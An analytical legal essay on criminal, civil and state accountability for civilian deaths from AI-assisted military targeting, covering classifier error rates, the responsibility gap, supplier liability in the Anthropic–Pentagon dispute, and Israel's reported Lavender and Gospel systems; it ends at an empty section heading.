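Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a defendant whose mistake of fact removes the mental element of the crime. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) gives three examples: a soldier who takes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank, a drone operator who takes mourners at a funeral for Taliban fighters, and a soldier who kills a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed toy is a grenade. According to Heller, none of them has committed a war crime if the belief was genuine, even if it was grossly negligent.

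That is probably right as a reading of the statute, but reasonableness still matters in practice. Judges have to infer what a commander believed from the information he had, and the more absurd the belief, the less likely they are to accept that he held it. The Galić trial judges also required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person in the same circumstances could not have believed that the victim was a fighter. A commander who says he trusted the software therefore has a better defence if he knew it had usually been right.

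The main authority on judging commanders without hindsight is the acquittal of General Lothar Rendulic on one charge at Nuremberg. In the autumn of 1944, Rendulic's army retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark, where he had houses, bridges, ports and communication lines destroyed so that the pursuing Soviet forces could not use them. The pursuit he expected never fully came, and the judges accepted that in retrospect there may have been no military necessity for any of the destruction (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). But a recall of divisions had cut Rendulic's strength by about half, the Soviets had ships and roads available, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges held that they had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and that he could honestly have concluded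 that the destruction was necessary. They acquitted him on this charge but convicted him on others.

Lawyers now usually state the Rendulic rule in terms of the information *reasonably available* to the commander, which is a little stricter than asking what he honestly concluded. An evaluation showing a high error rate is available to him even if he has left it unread in his inbox. The same judgment supports this stricter version. The judges, who were trying generals whose troops had killed thousands of people in reprisals, held that a commander may not plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters and must ask for more when the reports' "inadequacy appears on their face".

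This second ruling concerned generals governing occupied territory, who had a duty to know what was happening there. The Čelebići judges later declined to treat a failure to seek information as a crime in itself, so the earlier ruling is a better guide to what a diligent commander does than to whether a court will convict a commander who is not diligent.

### What a reasonable commander should know about the system

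The law on precautions and proportionality holds an attacker to the standard of a reasonable commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this commander as trained, competent and deciding under similar conditions. Such a commander would want to know the error rate of a system that proposes targets, but it is easy to use the wrong figure. In a territory with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2% are fighters, a classifier might catch 90% of the fighters and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

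| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Others | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The supplier can truthfully say that the classifier sorts 98.8% of people correctly and flags only 1% of civilians. Yet 9,800 of the 27,800 names on the list, about 35%, belong to civilians. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians produces many wrong names. The commander approves names on the list, so he needs to know what share of those names are wrong.

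Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that establishing the rate of false positives is the first precaution to take with such a system, because nobody can judge the other precautions without it. That seems right, but he first defines the rate as the share of non-targets that the system flags, and later uses the term for the share of flagged people who are not targets. In the example above, the first is 1% and the second is 35%.

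A quick human check may not help much. Wolf discusses a check that journalists reported for Lavender, in which an operator confirmed only that the proposed target was a man. If all the fighters in the example were men and half of the wrongly flagged people were women, this check, even if done without error, would leave 4,900 wrong names among 22,900, or about 21%.

Someone must also decide how closely a person has to match the profile before the system proposes him as a target. In Wolf's hypothetical, 99% of the people who fully match the profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters fully match it. Accepting partial matches would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. Wolf reads the duty to do everything "feasible" as a duty to weigh such gains and losses. Suppose a slower method would halve the errors. For every 1,000 names, it would spare 100 people if the original error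 rate were 20%, but only five if it were 1%. The law may require the delay in the first case but not in the second, so a commander who never asked for the error rate cannot tell whether he has to accept the delay.

The rate also depends on where the system is used. If the army moves the same classifier to a territory of the same size where only 0.5% of adults are fighters, it produces 14,450 names, of which only about 31% are correct. This assumes that it recognises people equally well in both places, which is optimistic. Bo points out that any accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not indicate how the model will perform in new circumstances. The commander should therefore ask where and on whom the testers measured the system's accuracy.

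A commander has to ask about the age of the data separately from the test results, because a system may test well even when its data is old. Testers compare the system's answers with a record of what is true. If that record is the same database that feeds the system, an answer based on an entry that went out of date years ago counts as correct. The building in the Minab strike is the obvious example of why a commander should ask when someone last confirmed an entry.

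It may be unrealistic to expect all this of a busy officer. Chris Jenks, a law professor, makes this objection to the Pentagon's principles for military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022). The principles' supporting document presumes that a commander's use of a system is "informed". Jenks imagines a weapon that keeps learning new targets after its legal review and may learn the wrong things from enemy deception. By the time the commander receives the system, other people will also have decided how much risk it may take, and the commander might not have agreed with them.

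Jenks is right that few commanders will understand how such a system works internally, but a commander can still ask what share of its proposals are wrong, where that figure comes from and how old the data are. If his staff cannot answer, the report he has is inadequate on its face, and under Miller's standard he should restrict the system's use until they can. Even if he has the figures, he may still use them badly. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which a commander who has seen the software's first estimate of civilian deaths keeps his own judgement close to it even when new information suggests a different figure.

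### Fifty approvals at a 10% error rate

Now suppose the commander has asked, and knows that 10% of the targets that reach him are wrong, roughly the rate journalists reported for Lavender. If he approves 50 in a week, he should expect five to be wrong. If the errors are independent, he is more likely than not to have approved at least one wrong target by the seventh approval, and by the fiftieth he can be 99.5% sure of it (1 − 0.9^50). Yet he can still truthfully say of each person that they were probably a fighter.

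Software errors are often not independent. If most of them come from one faulty matching rule, a week with no errors and a week with far more than five both become more likely. That weakens the claim that the commander was certain some error would occur, although the average number of victims stays the same.

To prove knowledge, a prosecutor would treat the 50 approvals as a single course of conduct. Under Article 30, the test is whether the commander was aware that a result would occur in the ordinary course of events, and a 99.5% probability is very close to virtual certainty. It shouldn't matter that he could not name the victims, since someone who fires into a crowd doesn't know whom he will hit either.

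The defence would answer that the man firing into a crowd aims at people he knows to be civilians, while this commander aimed each attack at a particular person he took for a fighter. The crime is directing an attack at civilians, which differs from foreseeing that one attack in a series will go wrong. The prosecutor's argument would also convict too many people, because anyone who runs a long air campaign can be nearly certain that some strike will hit the wrong person, whether the targets come from software, informants or pilots.

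The defence has the better argument under the Rome Statute, though no international court has decided the point. The nearest authority is the committee that reviewed the NATO bombing for the ICTY. It reasoned that if precautions work adequately in "a very high percentage of cases", a small number of failures does not necessarily make them inadequate. The committee was discussing the duty to verify targets, not guilt, and it did not specify a percentage. Five failures in 50 might meet its standard, but a list with 35% wrong names seems very unlikely to.

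Recklessness describes the commander's state of mind better, since he recognised a risk to civilians and accepted it. But every commander accepts some such risk, so a court applying that standard would have to ask whether he had a good reason. If an extra hour of checking would have exposed four of the five wrong names and he skipped it to keep up the pace, prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal would have had a case worth bringing. If he had already done everything feasible, the law of war permits the remaining risk.

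A different commander who approved the same 50 targets but never asked about the error rate would be negligent. He may have caused his state to breach its duty of precaution, and his own army may be able to discipline him, but the ICC could not convict him of attacking civilians.

The defence of mistake of fact is also harder to apply when the commander knows the system's error rate. The defence assumes that the commander believed something false, whereas a commander who knows the error rate believes only that something is likely. If there was a 90% chance that the target was a fighter, most people would accept that the commander believed it was one. At 65%, he thought so but knew there was about a one in three chance of killing a civilian, and at 31% he can't honestly claim to have believed it. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but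 it does not specify how much doubt is needed. Wolf thinks an extremely high rate of false positives may make the whole method an indiscriminate attack if the human operators do not correct it, but he does not suggest a threshold either.

### Mistakes without AI, and whether machines make the gap wider

Armies rarely punished mistakes in identifying targets severely before they had algorithmic targeting systems. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew were looking for a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list, and when their coordinates led them to an open field they picked the hospital because it roughly matched the description they had. The US military's investigation, published in April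 2016, found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative penalties such as reprimands or removal from command, and none faced criminal charges. The military's reasoning excluded the possibility of committing a war crime through recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal would have had to consider.

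On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The military had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack, and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, found no violation of the law, and called the strike an honest mistake. In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

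Two strikes are too few to show how often armies punish mistakes, though the publicity around these two probably made punishment more likely than usual. Such mistakes also cause much of the harm. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan.

Heller's objection to the accountability-gap argument starts from this record. He accepts that an autonomous weapon will sometimes kill civilians when nobody intended or foresaw it, and that nobody will then be criminally responsible. But the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake, or when the wind carries a bomb into a nearby neighbourhood. Critics would have to show that machines make such errors more often than people do, and he complains that they look at the limits of the technology and ignore the limits of human judgement.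 He also expects the gap to narrow after a first failure because, as Spadaro also argues, that failure puts the operator on notice.

Heller adds that involving many people can make accountability easier, since one of them may have known what the others did not. In his example, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who switched it on did not know it could do this, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, but as Ohlin points out, an accomplice needs a principal offender. The officer in Heller's example is innocent, so prosecutors would have to find another basis for charging the programmer.

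Bo concedes that the gap already exists. She mainly objects to comparing human error with machine error, because AI in targeting works through human decisions. People label the training data, choose the features and approve the targets, while the software shapes what those people see and how long they spend on it. An error may pass through all of these steps, so it is often impossible to attribute it to either the people or the software. There are also no good statistics on how often human targeteers are wrong, so the machine's error rate cannot be compared with theirs.

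Bo describes the facts of decision support better than Heller does. But her point about missing statistics weakens both sides, because if nobody can measure the human error rate, neither Heller nor his critics can show whether machines will leave fewer or more deaths unpunished. Her stronger argument is that a gap in the existing law is no reason to accept the same gap in future. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can blame somebody else's part of the process, and she expects software to add more parts to that process.

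Jenks asks whether the same mistake could be reasonable for a human and unreasonable for a machine. In the example, a commander sends out a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one, and the pilot and the software each mistake a school for an enemy command post. It is hard to see why the commander's guilt should differ between these first strikes. It might differ for later ones, because unchanged software is more likely than a pilot to repeat the mistake, which gives the commander more reason to ground the AI-enabled aircraft.

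Testers can estimate a classifier's error rate and record it, whereas an informant's reliability is usually a guess. That record could make it easier to hold commanders to account, but only if the law punishes taking a known and unjustified risk. The ICC requires something close to certainty, so a 10% error rate mostly helps the defence. Where recklessness is enough for liability, a commander may be safer if he never asks for the error rate.

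Bo expects the law to move towards liability based on risk and on failures of supervision. She wants the law to adapt, but she warns about who would bear the blame. In some aviation accidents, investigators still held the pilot responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Similarly, an offence of recklessly approving a strike could leave the blame with a captain who had a minute to look at each target and did not choose the data or the threshold.

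## Developers, data staff, suppliers and the state

The captain with a minute for each target works from data that other people collected, with a model that other people trained, at a threshold that other people set. An argument older than today's targeting software concludes that when such a system goes wrong, there may be nobody to blame at any of these stages. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. In outline:

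1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system takes its behaviour from data, so its builders cannot fully predict or control what it will do.
3. Its users did not build it, and can predict and control it even less.
4. The system cannot be responsible either, because punishing it would be meaningless.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

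Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

The third premise is weaker when a human still decides. The captain can control the strike without predicting what the model will do, because he can look at the house again or refuse to approve. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Simpson doubts that having such control always makes a person responsible. He imagines an operator who holds down a button to approve fire from a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds. She is formally in charge of every shot but has no time to judge any of them.

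Simpson thinks surprising advice has the same effect as speed. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game, partly through a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake. A commander who receives a plan like that cannot assess it by the usual military standards. She can only consider how reliable the system has been in general, and judging that is mainly the job of those who tested and approved it. Simpson therefore shifts responsibility to them and absolves a commander who follows the guidance for using the system.

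The comparison with Go suits battle plans better than targets. Players could confirm the value of AlphaGo's move only by continuing the game, but people can often check before a strike whether a warehouse holds flour. A commander who had time to check and didn't is still responsible. Simpson's argument is more convincing when the pace of work leaves no time to check, because then whoever set the pace made the most important decision.

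He also separates responsibility from blame. Somebody always authorised the system and so bears responsibility, even if nobody deserves blame for a particular death because the risk to civilians was proportionate and as low as the technology allowed. This weakens the second premise too. An official who fields a system knowing that one in ten of its targets is wrong has foreseen the harm well enough to answer for it, even though the official cannot predict which targets will be wrong.

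### Many hands and the nearest human

A different problem arises when many people each had some control and foresight but contributed only a little. Scharf and Bazzy mention this "problem of many hands" in discussing Lavender. Suppose four people in turn can catch a wrong address: a clerk who maintains the database, an engineer who tests the matching rule, an analyst, and the chair of the target board. Each check catches half of the errors that reach it. If all four do their checks, one error in 16 gets through. If all four skip them, every error gets through, yet each person can truthfully say that their own check would have stopped only half, so for any given strike, no single lapse more probably than not made the difference.

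Better organisation can reduce this problem, though it could not supply the foresight that Matthias and Sparrow think is missing. An army can name in advance one person who must confirm the address and answer for it, but this is also an easy way to produce a scapegoat.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of humans being blamed for not responding properly to a technical failure that nobody had anticipated. Simpson's gun operator is in the same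 position, and Simpson calls it exploitative to put her there so that the military can hold her liable.

It is unclear how often armies make a junior operator take the blame for everyone else. The US military did not do so after either the Kunduz or the Kabul strike. Blaming nobody may be the more common failure, at least while the law requires intent.

Both failures fall under what Holland Michel calls the "accountability surface", the degree to which a military can hold the people involved in the use of force accountable for undue harm. He adapts the term from cybersecurity, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which hackers can get at it, but a larger accountability surface is better. It includes every earlier decision, such as where to send a drone and which analysis made that area seem worth watching. It also depends on what a military does in practice, regardless of its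 rules. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes a related complaint that talk of a human "in the loop" ignores the people involved earlier in the process.

Counting more decisions does not automatically make the surface larger. A diagram from the 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons showed points of human involvement at every stage from development to use, implying that each point adds accountability. Holland Michel criticises the diagram, noting that more points may make it harder to work out who is responsible. The four people who skipped their checks are an example.

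He also thinks it is not entirely fair to blame the builders, since builders acting in good faith would have fixed any fault they knew about, and nobody can be blamed for a fault that nobody knew about. This excuses them too easily, because the engineer in the warehouse case knew about the fault and kept quiet, and another team might be unaware of a fault only because it skipped a test that any competent team would have run.

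### Helping with a crime

Suppliers can be guilty of war crimes. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to the SS. It convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no influence over the supply.

Under modern law, aiding and abetting requires a crime by someone else, help with that crime, and a guilty state of mind. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that the help have a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper know it would assist the crime. The Rome Statute sets a stricter mental requirement, that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime.

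The silent engineer in the warehouse case is not liable because there was no crime to help with. That changes if the commander knows about the flour and asks him to leave the fault in the model so that the recommendation looks genuine. If the engineer agrees in order to keep the contract, he is guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, because he knows he is helping with a crime. At the ICC, he could argue that his purpose was to keep the contract. The prosecutor might then use another part of Article 25, which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common criminal purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it.

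Scharf and Bazzy base their argument for upstream liability on that provision. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro, for which he had supplied weapons and support. Scharf and Bazzy read the judgment as emphasising contribution and causation over mental state. They would extend accessory liability to programmers, buyers and commanders who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards.

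The Katanga judgment does not extend as far as Scharf and Bazzy argue. The attackers at Bogoro meant to attack civilians, and the judges found that Katanga knew it. A targeting cell that tries to hit fighters but sometimes hits civilians has no such common purpose, and the provision requires that a contributor actually knew of the purpose, not merely that they should have known. Calling the software a "digital co-perpetrator" does not establish the underlying crime that accessory liability requires. If only knowing contributions count, an engineer also still has a reason not to look for faults, although Scharf and Bazzy expect accessory liability to stop developers from staying deliberately ignorant.

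Co-perpetration, in which several people commit a crime together, is even harder to prove. The ICC requires a common plan involving a crime, and an essential contribution from each person. An image labeller, a procurement officer and a captain who work on the same project but have never met do not share a plan to attack civilians. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake to use the Yugoslavia tribunal's broadest form of joint criminal enterprise, which makes members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes outside the original plan. Scharf and Bazzy answer that this doctrine still requires fault, that the Cambodia tribunal rejected it, and that the ICC has never applied it. It also requires an initial criminal plan, which an honest targeting operation does not have.

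The time between a person's contribution and a strike is less of a legal obstacle than proving what that person knew. A contractor may mislabel images in March, a supplier train the model in June, and a brigade lower the threshold in October, all before a strike in January. Holland Michel describes how such an error can spread, with a faulty detection leading planners to overvalue a target and then assign weapons to it. Prosecutors of an accomplice do not have to prove that the crime would have failed without his help, so the arithmetic of the four skipped checks would not by itself defeat a case. But the labeller in March does not know which building the army will strike in January, or whether anyone will misuse the model.

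A civil court could ask the simpler question of whether the supplier was careless, but American law protects military suppliers from many such claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers known to the manufacturer but not to the government. A firm could lose that defence if one of its engineers knew of such a danger and stayed silent.

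The firm would still have another defence, the combat exception in American tort law. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's computerised air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that, because of the exception, neither the Navy nor the companies owed the passengers a duty of care.

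### What a supplier can forbid, see and log

How much responsibility a supplier should bear also depends on what it can do once the military has its software. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put unusual detail about this on the public record. The facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relied largely on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

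Anthropic could forbid certain uses, but only by contract. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". On their face, these prohibitions did not prevent the Pentagon from using Claude for decision support, including to propose targets for a human to approve.

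Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the policy. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. Once the model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. Each new version was a completely new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before use.

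In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that the company might disable or alter the model during an operation, and that it had asked for an approval role. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

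This complaint is partly reasonable, because commanders do not want to depend on a phone call to a company during an operation, and elected governments have good reasons to keep such decisions for themselves. The claim about sabotage was weaker. According to the California court, the government backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

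Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limits by saying that Anthropic knew how its models fail and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that, at a May hearing, the company's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply decline to buy the model.

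On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under two statutes. A California court ruled for the company under one on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

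The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request.

Neither ruling decided who is responsible for a wrongful strike, but the facts of the cases are relevant to that question. A company that cannot see the prompts will rarely know about a crime in time to be an accomplice to it. It can still be responsible for what it knew on delivery, such as faults it found in testing, and for whether it warned the buyer. Those warnings go out of date, so a supplier would have to repeat its tests and warnings for each new model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)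 reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

The Pentagon's position would also make it harder for the Pentagon to blame its supplier for dangerous use. If the Pentagon alone decides how to use the model, and the supplier cannot read the prompts or the risk scores, only the Pentagon can notice such use.

### Liability without a guilty individual

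In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) argues that command responsibility and state responsibility together are enough to maintain accountability. When everyone involved has made an honest mistake, only state responsibility remains.

State responsibility works well when many people contribute to a violation. If a clerk, an engineer, an analyst and a board chair all serve in the state's armed forces, nobody has to divide the fault among them. The state answers for a private supplier's engineer mainly when the engineer acts on its instructions or under its control. But a state that fields a model without testing it properly may itself fail to take feasible precautions.

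Victims still have to show a breach, which is difficult if a reasonable mistake excuses the state. They also need a court that can hear the claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from suits in Italian courts over crimes its forces had committed in the Second World War, however serious the violations. Foreign victims usually depend on their own government to take up their case or on the attacking state to offer money. Iran sued the United States over the airliner, and in 1996 the two countries settled. Without admitting liability, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 for each death.

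Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault. Scharf and Bazzy's objection to it concerns criminal punishment, so it does not apply to a state that only has to pay compensation. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 convention makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978.

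The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed something similar for war. In 2016 she argued that states should answer for "war torts", serious violations by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty of a war crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Under the later version, the families in the warehouse case would need to prove only that the strike caused their loss, not that a phone call would have exposed the old database entry.

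Critics usually object that such payments compensate victims without deterring anyone, because the treasury pays, not the people who made the decisions. The airliner case supports this objection, since the US Navy later gave the captain of the *Vincennes* the Legion of Merit for his period in command, which included the attack.

Payments might still influence an organisation if they came out of the targeting programme's own budget. If about five of the 50 targets the commander approves each week are wrong, and each wrong strike kills one person, compensation at the 1996 rate would come to about $1.25 million a week. An extra hour of checking that caught four of the five errors would save about $1 million of that. An army that valued speed more than the savings could pay and continue as before, and unless the scheme also required an inquiry, nobody would have to explain why the targets were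 wrong.

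## What human approval of a recommendation shows

The Pentagon and the Israeli military both answer concerns about AI in targeting by pointing to the person who approves the strike. During the Iran war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a Pentagon official who placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command".

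That is correct, but officials offer it as reassurance, and it reassures only if the human could have stopped a bad strike. A captain who approves a wrong address in good faith commits no crime. If his approval also had no chance of catching the mistake, it didn't protect the family in the house, and it left no one to punish for their deaths. Witnesses raised the same doubt in Congress in September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

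### What a real decision needs

In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan when an American convoy below him came under fire from inside a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire came from. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that he and his wingman held back because they feared for the people nearby. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. No AI took part, but Cantwell clearly made a decision. He could see through night-vision goggles that no vehicles were exploding, he knew what a 500-pound bomb would do to the neighbouring houses, and he was free not to drop one.

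Someone who approves a software recommendation needs, among other things, time to check it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) raises the question of how much time reviewers need. No fixed number of minutes suits every case, because reviewers need long enough to make whichever check could change their minds. Twenty seconds is enough to see that a target is a man, but not nearly enough to find out whether he belongs to an armed group.

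The reviewer also needs information that the software has not already used. If a man scored highly because of his phone contacts, and she finds only those same contacts in his file, her agreement adds no evidence that the score is right. A recent photograph or an informant's report could contradict the score, so it provides some support for the score if it does not contradict it.

The person approving a recommendation has to be competent to judge the target and know how the system tends to fail. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) uses air-defence systems, which have automated parts of targeting since the 1960s, as a warning. Their operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them. They had little to do until they suddenly had seconds to act, when they might have lost track of the situation and might not understand the machine. Targeting staff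 could similarly lose their skills if they stop building target folders themselves.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a recommendation without penalty or extra work. If her superior counts approvals, or if she must write a page of reasons to refuse but none to approve, she will refuse less often than she should. And if a refused target goes to other reviewers until one accepts it, her refusal has only delayed the strike.

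The person who signs need not meet all of these conditions. A commander may reasonably spend a minute on a target that an analyst examined for two days, just as he relies on his staff to check fuel and weather. In that case, the analyst's work provides the control, and the commander's signature is not evidence that the analyst did that work.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting systems comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposes people. A third system, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracks phones to detect when a listed person goes home.

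The Israeli military (IDF) first used the Gospel in 2021. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that officers described using a checklist to review its proposals during the war that began in October 2023. One officer complained that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". By the IDF's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the number had passed 22,000 by mid-December, and that the military claims the Gospel reduced civilian casualties.

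Lavender reportedly gave Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants scores from 1 to 100 for their likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and looked for them in other people. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. For the first two weeks of the war, intelligence staff checked samples of the list by hand. They stopped when a sample came out 90% accurate, and from then on officers treated the list as an order that needed no further cross-checking.

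Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces a passage from Abraham's report in which one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays Guardian interviews in which an officer said he contributed nothing to the process beyond "a stamp of approval". The officers said that before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, but that once the war began, their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets.

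If this is accurate, the people giving approval lacked sufficient time, independent information and freedom to refuse. The evidence is well known but limited. The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed officer. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

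The IDF rejects the account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research. The IDF says the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. It also says neither system may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

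Much of this could be true alongside the officers' account, because the IDF is mainly describing what its procedures require, while the officers described what people did under pressure. In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Christopher Elliott tries to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that the military designed Lavender as a store of intelligence on persons of interest but may in practice have used it to validate targets. That would explain much of the difference, but it cannot resolve the direct contradiction over whether Lavender scores people at all.

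Three American political scientists also challenge the 20-second figure. In a footnote to their 2026 study of military cadets, they judge the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That would partly clear the operators, but it would place the important decision with whoever chose those levels, far removed from the approval of any single strike.

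Even lawyers who agree on the facts disagree about what to conclude from them. Those who defend Israel's practice argue that the software is used only at the intelligence stage, before corroboration and legal review. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the premise that such systems are simply an aid and so raise no special legal problem. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. Wolf thinks the debate has focused too much on the operators and their time, and wants lawyers to look at the system's false positives. Gary Corn, a law professor who used to advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether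 it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI used to produce it.

These positions are closer than they look, because the law requires more checking when a system is wrong more often. When one name in ten is wrong and better checks are available, it is very hard to argue that checking only the target's sex meets the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The real dispute is a factual one about whether anyone in the Israeli process made those better checks.

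### Cadets, students and wrong advice

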